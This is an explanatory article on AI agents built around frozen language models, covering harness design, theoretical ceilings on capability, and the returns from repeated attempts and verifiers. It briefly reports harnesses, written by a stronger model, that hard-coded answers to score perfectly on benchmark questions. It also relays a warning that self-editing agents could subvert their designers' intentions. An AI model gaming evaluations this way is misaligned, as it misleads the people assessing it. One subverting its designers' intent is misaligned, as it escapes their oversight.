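# Agents built on frozen language models, and how the model limits what they can do

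## What a frozen model is and how an agent is built around it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or searching the web, with little human direction. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each action. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Ordinary software gives the model instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results to it. Engineers call this software the harness, or scaffold, and the model inside it is the agent's backing model.

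In nearly all of these agents, the model does not change while the agent works. An agent may still get better at a job over a day or a month, but the improvement has to come from changes to the harness or to the text it sends the model. How much an agent can improve this way matters for forecasting what agents will be able to do and for overseeing many agents that run on one model.

### Weights, training and inference

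A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the network better at predicting a huge body of text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

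Running the finished model is called inference. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different outputs. Each model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, in a single call. Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That is very roughly 150,000 English words, and a large code base can exceed it.

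A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while the agent uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Users' conversations don't change the weights. Developers may collect feedback from them, but they use it to train a new version, which they test and release separately. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the time between updates at weeks to months. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a much shorter cycle, in which training on live use produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as often as every five hours.

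One reason to freeze a model is that changing its weights takes a great deal of data and computing power. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that improves by rewriting its stored instructions, says that most agents run on frozen models because constant updates are costly and complex.

Updates can also do damage. The network stores what it has learned across the same weights, so adjusting them to fit new material tends to disturb what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, therefore calls for operators to repeat a standard set of tests after every update, to catch improvements that break something else.

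Safety testing depends on freezing even more directly. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its report describes one particular set of weights and stays valid only as long as users get those weights. The Oxford paper illustrates the alternative with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users push back when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. If the assistant updates toward whatever satisfies users, it refuses less and less, and the original test of its refusals no longer describes it. This is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible because the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* makes the related point that current evaluations examine a system as released, and so miss what it may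 become afterwards.

A provider also typically serves many customers from the same weights. An update based on one customer's session would alter the model for all the others, and might expose that customer's confidential material to a competitor. Separate weights for each customer would prevent the leak but could make the model's behavior inconsistent. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, whereas static weights support this expectation: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

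A chatbot can still recall a user's name because the surrounding software looks it up and adds it to the text that the model receives. Agents work the same way on a larger scale.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as "run this command". If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

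A tool here is ordinary code that the harness can run. As Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Phronix*, the model only emits text. A tool therefore has to carry out every step that interacts with the outside world.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the page that introduces the project to newcomers. The table follows that task through four calls. Bolin skips the edit itself, so the replies to calls 2 and 4 show an obvious way to make it.

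| Call | Text the model receives | Text the model returns | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, a list of tools, file permissions, the current folder, and the user's request | A request to print README.md | Prints the file and captures its contents |
| 2 | Everything in call 1, plus the print request and the file's contents | A command that writes a diagram into the file | Runs the command and captures the result |
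| 3 | Everything in call 2, plus the edit command and its result | A message that the diagram is in place | Shows the message to the user and waits |
| 4 | Everything in call 3, plus that message and the user's reply that the diagram lacks the bike shed | A command that corrects the diagram | Runs the command and continues the loop |

The model keeps nothing between these calls. The words "the diagram" make sense at call 4 only because the harness has sent the whole history again. If the harness had left the README's contents out of call 2, the model could only have output a guess at them or a second request for the file. The provider stores some computation from earlier calls and reuses it when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. This makes the new call cheaper, but the model can't use the stored computation to recover text that is missing from the prompt.

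When a session ends, anything the harness has not saved is lost. Devarajan and colleagues had an agent add performance tracing to a genomics program. It succeeded after 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens, and along the way it discovered, among other things, that the tracing software needed an extra setting to build. It wrote none of this down, so a second run would have had to discover it all again.

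That agent paired Anthropic's Claude Code harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. Similarly, Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any service that accepts the same request format. The model and harness are separate parts, and either can change while the other stays the same.

### The loop as a formula

The whole loop fits in one line:

a_t ~ p_θ( · | f_C(history, memory, tool results) )

Here a_t is the model's output at call number t, either a tool request or a message, and θ (theta) is all the model's weights. p_θ( · | x) is the set of probabilities that a model with those weights gives to every possible output when its input is the text x. The dot stands for the output, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The function f_C is the harness's procedure for turning everything it has at hand into one text, and C is the harness's own code and settings, including its instructions and tool descriptions.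 History covers the session so far, memory is what the harness saved from earlier sessions, and tool results are what the latest actions produced.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an early version of the formula, with an agent's choice written as π(a_t | c_t). The context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t) lists every observation o and action a so far, so f_C does little more than join them in order.

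When θ is fixed, p_θ assigns the same probabilities to the same text on the agent's first day and on its thousandth. If the agent behaves differently and the random draw doesn't explain it, the text must have changed, which happens only when C or one of the three inputs changes. The harness can also draw several outputs and choose among them, or block an action before it takes effect, but neither changes the probabilities.

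This still allows for real improvement. *Memento-Skills* writes the case of an agent with a memory as

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

where s is the current situation, M the stored memory, c one item in it, μ the probability that the harness retrieves that item, and p_LLM the frozen model. Suppose that a model runs a project's tests with probability 0.3 when the prompt contains only the task, and 0.9 when the prompt also contains a note naming the right command. If the harness finds the note 80% of the time, the agent runs the tests with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Before anyone wrote the note, the figure was 0.3. The agent has plainly improved, and yet the model's two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.9, are what they always were. Nor could the note have pushed the agent past 0.9, which is a small instance of a ceiling: the best performance that any harness could get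 from a given frozen model.

### Where the design came from

Programs of this general kind are much older than language models. From the 1960s Allen Newell, later with Herbert Simon, modelled problem solving with production systems, which are lists of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In their textbook example, a thermostat turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Later researchers built such rules into cognitive architectures, programs that imitate the organization of human thought. Soar, the best known of these, repeatedly compares its stored rules with a working memory of the current situation and applies the rule that fits best. According to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the approach lost ground because it suited only problems that people could describe in formal logic and required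 them to write a great many rules in advance.

ReAct, in 2022, showed that a language model could do without most of that preparation. Yao and colleagues took PaLM, a frozen Google model with 540 billion weights, and put a few worked examples in its prompt. The model then produced a mix of actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and "thoughts", which are passages of reasoning that affect only the text of later prompts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store, this beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of examples, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, while the same model reasoning without any search answered 29.4%. Combining ReAct with a majority vote over several lines of reasoning reached 35.1%.

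Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on tasks like those in ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. If so, ReAct was weaker evidence of general planning ability than it first appeared. Under either explanation, the improvement came from the prompt, because the model's weights did not change.

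Auto-GPT popularized the idea. Toran Bruce Richards released it as a free program on March 30, 2023. Users gave it a goal in plain language, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4 to divide the goal into smaller tasks, then worked through them with web browsing and file tools. Users did not have to prompt it at every step.

By then every group had its own vocabulary, and later that year Sumers and colleagues, including ReAct's first author Shunyu Yao, proposed a common one. They describe an agent by its memories, its possible actions and the procedure that chooses among them. In their framework, the language model takes the place of hand-written rules, though nobody can read its billions of weights the way a person can read a rule. They also divide an agent's know-how into an implicit part, stored in the weights (θ in the formula above), and an explicit part, written in the agent's code (C). An agent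 can in principle revise either, but Sumers and colleagues describe retraining the model as costly and warn that an agent that edits its own code can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

### How researchers score agents

Scoring an agent requires a verifier, something that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. This is usually a suite of automatic tests for code, and may be a program that checks proofs for mathematics. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out the standard way of estimating pass@k, with unit tests as the verifier. The two measures can differ widely. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 25%, but pass@10 is nearly 95%.

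An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, using timings of people on a range of mostly software tasks. The agent itself usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

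Equal ratios on this scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

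METR always evaluates a model inside a harness. Before each evaluation, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness (sometimes ReAct, sometimes Codex or Claude Code) and adjust the harness to remove spurious failures. The time horizon published under the model's name therefore measures how the model performs in that particular harness.

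## In what sense a fixed model limits an agent

A model's time horizon might be longer in a better harness, which leaves open what limit, if any, belongs to the model itself.

### Three meanings of the limit

"The model's limit" can mean three things. The first is the model's elicited performance, which is the score an agent gets in a given harness with a given budget. The second is the best score over all the harnesses anyone has tried. The third is the ceiling, which is the best score over every harness the model could use or build. The ceiling is usually written V*(W), where W is the model's weights (θ in the formula for the agent loop).

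An invented example shows how they differ. A frozen model attempts 100 tasks in harness A, which offers only a command line, and then in harness B, which adds web search and a file for notes. The last column lists what the best possible harness would achieve, which nobody could know in practice.

| Number of tasks | Harness A | Harness B | Best possible harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | solved | solved | solved |
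| 8 | solved | failed | solved |
| 12 | failed | solved | solved |
| 13 | failed | failed | solved |
| 25 | failed | failed | failed |
| Total solved | 50 | 54 | 75 |

The model scores 50 in harness A and 54 in harness B, so 54 is the best score over the harnesses tried. A harness that ran both and always kept the right answer would score 62, but it would need a verifier to identify that answer. The ceiling is 75, so the elicitation gap (the ceiling minus the measured score) is 25 tasks for harness A and 21 for harness B.

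Experiments can fill in the columns for A and B but not the last column, because it covers harnesses that nobody has written yet. If a new harness solves more tasks, the ceiling is at least that high, but even a thousand failures on the remaining tasks would not prove that the next harness will fail too.

Real agents also fail on different tasks in different harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found the same on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, and concluded that the effects of model and harness are hard to separate cleanly.

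The same model's scores can also differ widely between harnesses. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios know, believe or want. Its average accuracy was 48.8% with a plain prompt. Various models then wrote harnesses for it, using 195 solved examples and without seeing the test questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% in harnesses it wrote for itself and 87.5% in harnesses written by the stronger GPT-5.5, with a best run of 91.2%. It reached 93.9% in a harness designed by people.

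The ceiling on these questions is therefore at least 93.9%. But GPT-5.4-mini scores much lower with the harnesses it can build than with those it can use, so anyone making a claim about "every harness" has to specify which kind they mean.

### Why gains in a bounded score shrink to zero

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) makes the most explicit argument that frozen weights set an upper limit on what an agent can do. The argument starts with an agent that keeps revising its own work, such as a program it drafts, tests and edits.

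Let z_0 be the first draft and z_t the draft after round t. V(z) is the quality of a draft on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance the share of tests that the program passes. Suppose that round t improves the average quality by at least η_t (eta), a positive number:

E[V(z_t)] ≥ E[V(z_{t−1})] + η_t

E[ ] means the average over the model's random draws. Adding up these inequalities for rounds 1 to T cancels all the intermediate drafts and leaves

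η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T ≤ E[V(z_T)] − V(z_0) ≤ 1 − V(z_0)

The right-hand side is the room for improvement left after the first draft. It doesn't depend on T, so the agent's gains can't add up to more than that, however many rounds it runs. An endless series of positive numbers has a finite total only if the numbers shrink toward zero, so the gains must too.

If the first draft passes 40% of the tests, for example, 60 percentage points remain, so at most 12 rounds can each add 5 points or more, and at most 60 can each add one point or more. Real agents sometimes make a draft worse, but the same limits apply to gains in the best score so far.

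The theorem is true but weak. It doesn't establish when the gains will fade, and it allows twenty nearly useless rounds followed by a large jump. It also doesn't guarantee a good final draft, since an agent could stall at 45%. The proof requires the score to have a maximum, so it doesn't apply to an open-ended measure, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gain per round fell from 9.7 percentage points to 3.6 and then 3.3. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it fell from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9. But tasks the agent had already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds, and the remaining tasks were harder, so some decline would have appeared anyway.

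Data from a software company were no more conclusive. Over 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next, consistent with the levelling off that the theorem predicts. But it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so ordinary editing could also explain the decline.

### The reachable set and the frozen-weight corollary

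The theorem does not cover where an agent levels off or whether that level can change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues answer these questions using the reachable set, which is all the changes an agent can arrive at with its current model and harness.

If the reachable set stays fixed and no draft in it scores above B, the derivation above works with B in place of 1. The gains then add up to at most B − V(z_0), and average quality levels off at or below B. If the set keeps growing fast enough for every round to add at least a fixed amount c > 0, then average quality after T rounds is at least V(z_0) + cT, which eventually passes any fixed level.

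This second case can't arise with a score that can't exceed 1, such as the share of tasks solved. There, a growing reachable set can only raise the plateau or delay it. On an open-ended measure, growth still doesn't guarantee avoiding a plateau, because the gains fade if each addition to the set is worth less than the one before.

On one account, an agent's reachable set can grow even when its model is frozen. For example, an agent stuck on a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, might write a small script that runs the test in isolation. The agent can then check repairs that it couldn't check before, so its reachable set has grown, although the model's weights are the same.

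They write the whole system as S = (W, C), where C is the harness, and make two assumptions:

- M1: rewriting C can enlarge the reachable set while W stays the same.
- M2: there is a ceiling V*(W) that the system's score can't exceed in any harness the model can construct.

The frozen-weight corollary follows by setting B = V*(W). The agent's score levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise that ceiling. Before the score levels off, progress can be uneven, because a new tool may restart gains that seemed to have ended. The paper also applies the argument to groups of agents and uses it to advise auditors.

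The algebra has been checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can't check whether M1 and M2 hold for real agents, and according to the paper, nobody has measured either.

They propose an experiment that they regard as decisive, but they did not run it. It would put one frozen model in four harnesses of increasing power. The agent would have no tools in the first, could run tests in the second, could also search code in the third, and in the fourth could write new tools during a run and keep them. Every harness would get the same tasks and number of rounds, and the experimenters would record the gain per round and pass@k.

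The experiment would support M1 if the richer harnesses solve tasks that the simpler ones fail no matter how many attempts are allowed. If pass@k is the same in all four, these harnesses don't extend what the model can do. The experiment could not establish M2, however, because no finite list of harnesses can rule out a better one. OpenAI's safety framework, which the paper quotes, similarly treats any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

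### Can a harness extend a model's reach?

Some evidence supports M1, and part of it is a mathematical proof. Suppose the task is to decide whether any route leads from junction s to junction t on a map of one-way streets. A harness can do this by asking the model only simple questions, such as whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and extends it until it reaches t or finds no new junctions. For N junctions, this takes at most N² questions.

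Current language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove that such a model, working alone, must fail at the same job on some maps if it writes only a short chain of reasoning before its answer. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which means roughly that a fixed number of parallel steps can't replace a search through a network.

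A chain is "short" if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof doesn't cover models that reason at greater length, as many current models do. The result is therefore best read as showing that a harness can supply working steps the model would otherwise have to write out itself.

The same researchers tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. The model alone solved about 31% of the problems in a single attempt. A harness that called the model 85 times, first to collect separate attempts and then to repeatedly combine them into new solutions, reached 43.6%. When Gai and colleagues trained a copy of the model to reproduce the harness's transcripts in one pass, the copy levelled off near 36%.

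The harness clearly helped, but the higher score doesn't settle M1. The extra calls may have made the model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, without enabling it to solve any new ones. The unrun experiment would test this with pass@k.

If a harness expands what an agent can do, most of the gain may come from a few basic parts, such as a command line and a way to edit files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply with these parts and then levels off, and that more elaborate harnesses mostly improve safety and convenience. It offers this as an intuition, supported by the example of Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal harness with a reported score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software issues.

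There is also no sharp line between using the current reachable set and enlarging it. When an agent writes a new test, it seems to be doing ordinary reasoning about the code, but running the test works like acquiring a new tool. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they have no principled way to classify such cases.

A larger reachable set isn't always an advantage. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn a rule from random examples and can modify themselves. It proves that the standard guarantee of successful learning holds only if the family of rules the agent can reach has limited capacity. Without that limit, changes that look useful to the agent can make a learnable task unlearnable.

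### When the ceiling is a perfect score

Every score out of 100 has a maximum, so M2 is informative only if V*(W) is below that maximum. But there are at least two ways for a harness to get a perfect score from almost any model.

The crude way is to put the answers in the harness. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, several of the models that wrote harnesses did something close to this. One group of questions, called BigToM, depended on whether a character had seen a change take place, and these models turned that pattern into fixed rules. In GPT-5.5's harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on this group rose from 50.3% to 100%, a score that reflects the code as much as the model. Across all the questions, 31 of the 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini contained code that solved some of them by rule.

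The other way is brute force. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that when a task has a verifier, a program can list every possible answer and check each one. If a solution exists, the program will eventually find it. The program needs no knowledge of the subject, and the model contributes nothing. With unlimited time, V*(W) is therefore a perfect score on every solvable task of this kind, however weak the model.

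What training buys is speed. Achille and Soatto start from a classical result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff about a universal solver, a single program that can attack any task with a verifier:

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

T_A is the time the best specialized method A takes, ℓ(A) is the length of A's description in bits, and T_U is the time the universal solver takes. If A's description is 100 bits long, the universal solver may need about 10³⁰ times as long as A. If earlier experience lets the solver describe A in 40 bits, the factor falls to about 10¹². The solver eventually succeeds with or without that experience, but the experience reduces the factor by about a billion billion times.

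A useful ceiling therefore needs a resource budget b. It could be written as V*(W, b), the best score achievable within that budget. The budget has to cover the harness's own computing as well as calls to the model. Otherwise, the harness could do the brute-force search without using any of the budget. Achille and Soatto similarly recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing, because measuring accuracy alone favors exhaustive search.

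### New information and stronger models

Even with a budget, M2 fails if the harness can call on something better than the model inside it. Suppose one of a weak model's tools sends questions to a much stronger model. The weak model can forward every task and pass back the replies. The system's score will then be close to the stronger model's, so the weak model's fixed weights no longer determine how high the system can score.

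A stronger model can have a similar effect without any live connection. GPT-5.5 did part of the work in advance by analysing the solved examples and writing the code for the harnesses, and it was not running when GPT-5.4-mini used them to answer the test questions.

Missing facts are a separate problem, because no amount of reasoning can make up for them. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a simple example in which a person secretly chooses 0 or 1 and the agent has to name the number. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, no method can guarantee a correct answer, however much computing the agent has. One truthful message from the person solves the problem. The same applies to a customer's unstated preference or the result of an experiment nobody has done.

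Lu therefore counts every outside source as a separate resource. An agent can do more once it has access to a database, even if its code stays the same, but it may gain no new information by rewriting all its code. Some systems retrain the model on the agent's own output, which changes W, so the corollary does not apply to them.

A statement such as "this model can't do that task in any harness" is incomplete without a budget, a list of the outside sources the harness may use, and a decision about who may write the harness.

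### What a frozen model can compute

A harness with a memory removes one limit that the theory of computation places on a language model. With randomness switched off and a bounded input, the model alone is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long and deeply nested expression.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a frozen Google model. In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Schuurmans chose a machine that has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1, but is universal, meaning it can run any program. A table of rules determines each step. For example, if the machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 0,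 moves one place to the right and enters state B.

The harness stores the tape and one prompt for each state. It works in a cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. It sends this text to the model, which returns a line giving the new symbol, the direction and the next state.
3. It copies these values into memory and starts again.

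Schuurmans restricted the harness's own code to simple pattern matching so that the harness couldn't do the computing itself. Only 29 different prompts can ever occur, and the model gave the right output for each one when Schuurmans ran them all, so the machine will run correctly for any number of steps. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), showed that a language model can do the same without a separate memory if its chain of reasoning can grow without limit.

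A frozen model in a suitable harness can therefore, in principle, carry out any computation that a computer can, but this tells us very little about what an agent can do in practice. Schuurmans found the model's behavior brittle. It could follow "if … then" instructions but was unreliable with "if … then … else", and other models failed the test. The construction also needs unlimited memory and one call to the model for every elementary step, so a billion-step calculation would take a billion calls.

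More importantly, the program came from outside the model. The model only looked up entries in a small table, which a few lines of ordinary code could have done. Universality doesn't tell us whether a model can find the program that solves a hard problem.

Lu proves a limit on what an agent can achieve by revising itself. Let A be the outside source of answers that an agent may consult, and let C(A) be the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can answer correctly for every input. (This C is unrelated to the harness.) Lu considers an agent that may rewrite its problem-solving code, its tests and the procedure by which it improves itself. If every step of the rewriting is computable with A, the agent can never solve a problem outside C(A). This is because a single program with access to A can simulate the agent's entire history, treating each rewritten part as data.

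So no such agent can decide, for every program that uses A, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem for programs that use A, and the agent can't solve it however many times it revises itself.

Lu states that the boundary "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". Lu gives the example of an agent that has a slow but correct method for some problem and stores the answers to more and more cases. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, while the agent stays within C(A).

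Together, the two results imply that an agent with ordinary digital tools can compute anything a computer can, given enough memory and time, and that rewriting itself will never expand what it can compute. Any two models that can follow Schuurmans's 29 prompts have the same limit in this sense, even if one is far more capable than the other. They differ in which solutions they find, how reliably they carry them out, and how much time and computing they need. V*(W) can differ between them only if it includes a budget.

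## Repeated attempts, checking and long tasks

The simplest way to use more compute with a frozen model is to run it again. The software draws each token at random, so a second attempt can succeed after the first fails. On short tasks, this can multiply an agent's score if something can identify the successful attempt. On long tasks, the same randomness makes failure more likely because the agent can make a mistake at every step.

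### What repetition can do

Suppose that one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.02, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. If p = 0, pass@k is zero for every k.

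The formula holds for one task, and applying it to a benchmark's average score can badly mislead. Take an agent that scores 2% on some benchmark. If p is 0.02 on every task, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 87% of them. If p is 0.04 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half, the agent still scores 2%, but a hundred attempts at each will solve only about 49%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k task by task. They run N attempts, count the C correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one correct answer:

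1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Then they average over the tasks.

It's hard to show that p is exactly zero. A model with p = 1.2% would fail all 256 attempts about one time in twenty. A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce the right one, but this is brute-force search again. In practice, a p of "zero" means that correct answers are too rare to find within the budget.

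*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how much repeated attempts can help. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, made up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%) and cost less in total ($10.80 against $51).

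These models are long out of date, but the results illustrate both cases of the formula. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained less code.

### Picking out the right answer

If each attempt is right with probability p = 0.02, a hundred attempts produce two right answers on average. Picking one of the hundred at random gives a right answer 2% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. To benefit from the other 99, the harness needs a verifier to identify the right answers.

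Where there is no automatic checker, harnesses commonly use a majority vote, which takes the most frequent final answer, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tried both with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the biggest improvement from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote can't find the right answer if the model gives some wrong answer more often, and extra votes only make the wrong result more certain.

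Harder tasks also need better verifiers. Suppose that a test suite accepts every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. When p = 0.02, the first program to pass is correct with probability

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%

When p = 0.001, the figure is only 9%, because false passes far outnumber real ones. Real test suites do give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They also found that for 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct.

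A harness that only asks the model to reconsider its answer has a much weaker check than one that runs tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement, ranks the available signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to the model's own assessment. It reports that the strength of demonstrated improvement follows this ranking.

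### Returns to extra computing

The survey also points to one of the more systematic measurements of how much extra computing helps. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods in 34 configurations, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The first method was a majority vote, and the second had the model criticize and revise its own answer. In the third, debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers and revised their own. In the fourth, mixture-of-agents, several copies answered and further calls merged their answers over one or more layers.

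| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer with step-by-step reasoning | 64.3% |
| Majority vote over 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate with 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents with 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

The peak gain was 7.1 points, using about 20 times as much computation as a single answer. Self-revision did worse than the single answer despite using more computation. The 7.1-point gain is much smaller than the 40-point gain on SWE-bench Lite, probably in large part because an agent taking a multiple-choice exam has to choose one answer without being able to test it.

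The ranking of the methods is less certain than the overall gain. A score near 70% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, later got a different result on the same benchmark, where neither debate nor mixture-of-agents beat a majority vote that used as many tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues had matched the methods by estimated running time, so the two experiments used different measures of equal computing.

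*PACE* also audits nine earlier studies, and its results show that much of the apparent benefit of collaboration comes from repeated sampling. In 123 of the studies' comparisons, a group of communicating agents beat a single answer, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also sample repeatedly. In one study, across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a simple vote over the same five agents' answers from before the debate averaged 74.7%.

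Researchers also seem to disagree about which tasks gain most. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found very little benefit on the hardest questions. Wunderlich and colleagues found the largest gain on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4%, and hardly any on easy ones. But their "hard" group included every question the model got right less than a quarter of the time. For many of those, p is small but above zero, which is where extra attempts can help most.

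Models can also use more compute within one attempt by reasoning for longer before they answer. The gains from this have become small at the highest reasoning settings. On *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, moving GPT 5.4 Pro from its second-highest setting to its highest raised its estimated ability by 0.012 units, well within the margin of error. Across models, going from medium to high helped logical reasoning about twice as much as world knowledge. That fits the earlier point that more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

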